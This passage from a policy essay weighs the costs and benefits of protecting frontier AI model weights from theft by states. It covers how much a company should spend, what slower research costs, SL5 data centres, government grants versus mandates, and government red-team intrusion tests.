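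Stolen weights are worth less to a state that could soon develop a similar model itself. In *After Mythos*, a 2026 memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and Covino put China's AI industry about seven to eight months behind the American frontier. A Chinese developer that stole the best American model would gain at most about that much time, and less if it could already use an open model that was almost as good.

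The loss from a theft therefore shrinks as a model ages. In the illustration, the amount the company should spend falls from $43 million to $25 million once the potential loss has halved to $1 billion, and to zero once the loss is down to $200 million. A building can still be a good investment, because the company can use it to protect the next model.

A short lead can also have lasting effects. A thief who used a stolen model to speed up its own AI research might still benefit after the model became obsolete. A government that used it to find zero-days or design a weapon might too.

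### What slower research costs

How much delay is worth accepting depends on how likely a theft is. Suppose a company is six months ahead of a rival that keeps up a steady pace, and a theft would wipe out the lead. Security measures that cut the yearly risk of theft from 10% to 1% save, on average, 9% of that lead, or about half a month. If the measures slow research by more than about 4.5%, the company loses more of its lead over the year than they save.

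But if stronger security cut the risk of a state stealing the weights from 60% to 10%, it would save three months of lead on average, and a slowdown of up to 25% would be worth accepting. People who believe a determined state could take a frontier model almost whenever it liked should therefore accept much larger delays than people who think theft is unlikely, provided the stronger security works.

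This calculation counts only the lead over a rival and leaves out the harm that criminals or terrorists could do with a copy of the weights, which is a reason to accept a larger slowdown. But strict security also delays safety research, much of which involves testing the newest models, and that is a reason to accept a smaller one.

The slowdown depends on where the company applies its strictest rules. Fixed software and limited connections would frustrate researchers but matter less to someone running a finished model for one government department. Brundage recommends reserving the strictest protection for a few models and expects its cost to fall with experience. Single sign-on, which lets people use one login for many systems, made companies more secure and their employees' work easier. It is too early to know whether weight security will do the same.

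### Who should pay?

Public estimates of the cost are few and rough. Nevo writes that full-scale SL5 data centres would need tens of billions of dollars. He doesn't say how much of that is for security rather than the chips, power and buildings that any large data centre needs. Those probably make up much of the total, and a company would have to pay for them anyway.

If security alone cost $20 billion, the expected loss would have to be at least $54 billion to justify the spending under Gordon and Loeb's ceiling. With a 10% chance of theft, the theft would have to do more than $540 billion of damage. The required loss could be much lower against an attacker who keeps trying harder, and the sites would also protect many models over many years. Even so, a company would never build such a site on its own to avoid losses on the scale of the $2 billion illustration.

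Hendrycks and colleagues mention a larger sum, several hundred billion dollars, for a project in data centres buried deep enough to survive missiles. They also expect construction to take three to five times as long as usual. Burying data centres protects against sabotage, so a developer worried only about theft would not need to do it.

Nevo wants the government to lead the building programme. It would begin with a feasibility study and small pilot sites that run finished models but don't train new ones. The pilots could handle sensitive government work and serve as an emergency refuge for a model found to be critical only after training. The government would own the later full-scale sites, and public-private partnerships would run them, much like the Department of Energy's national laboratories.

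Rosen and Covino also recommend a small pilot for running models, partly to find out what advanced security costs. A pilot is a sensible first purchase because it would provide some of the missing cost figures for a small fraction of the price of a full site. They ask Congress for at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. Only some of that money would go towards protecting weights, because it would cover the centre's whole remit, including testing models.

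The government has already done some of the cheaper work. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, describes a draft NIST published that summer on threats to AI data centres and gaps in their defences. The draft makes only basic recommendations, but any developer can use it without paying for its own study.

Shared research may be the best use of public money. In the illustration, if research made defences twice as effective, the company's best level of spending would fall from $43 million to $35 million and its risk would fall from 3.2% to 2.2%. The company would become safer without needing a grant or a legal order, and so would any competitor that used the same tools. Brundage's priorities are confidential computing, which companies can't yet use for models of this size, and free, well-documented software that lets staff use and fine-tune a model without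 being able to take it.

If a government grant covered 90% of the company's extra security costs, the company would spend the full $180 million, which is the best amount for society. Taxpayers would contribute $162 million, including most of the $43 million that the company would have spent anyway. Paying only for security beyond that first $43 million would cost taxpayers $137 million, but officials would have to know what the company would have spent without the grant. They could approximate this by funding only measures that no developer buys for commercial reasons, such as hardware meant to withstand a state's spies.

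In a 2015 survey by Gordon and colleagues, executives said that cost sharing, grants and tax incentives would do the most to make them spend more on security. This is weak evidence that grants are the best policy, because firms like being given money. The executives also said that shared information and faster security clearances would do little to raise their spending. Hendrycks and colleagues want the government to share intelligence with AI companies, as does Nevo. Their proposals may still make sense, because the survey covered companies in general, few of which would have needed secret information about a foreign service's plans.

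The government could instead require stronger security and leave developers to pay for it. Developers could pass on some of the cost to customers, who benefit from the models, and taxpayers wouldn't have to subsidise some very valuable companies. A rule for all American developers would also stop any of them from gaining an advantage by spending less on security. But it wouldn't bind their foreign competitors, and it would work badly for defences that don't exist yet, because developers couldn't buy them.

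Gordon and colleagues found that rules can also make a firm less secure. If a firm has a fixed security budget and already spends it well, an order to buy particular defences takes money from something more useful. This is less likely to happen if the law requires the firm to stop certain attackers, and regulators check whether it can, than if the law lists products to install. The firm might still need a bigger budget.

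It would be reasonable for developers to pay for defences against criminals and insiders, who threaten the developers' own business, and for the government to pay for research, pilot sites and part of the extra cost of stopping states. Unlike a nuclear plant, a developer can't leave defence against enemy states entirely to the government, so public money should come with tests of its defences by government teams posing as attackers. Nevo suggests that American intelligence and military hackers should try to break into important AI systems every three months, using zero-days, physical intrusion and borrowed staff credentials.
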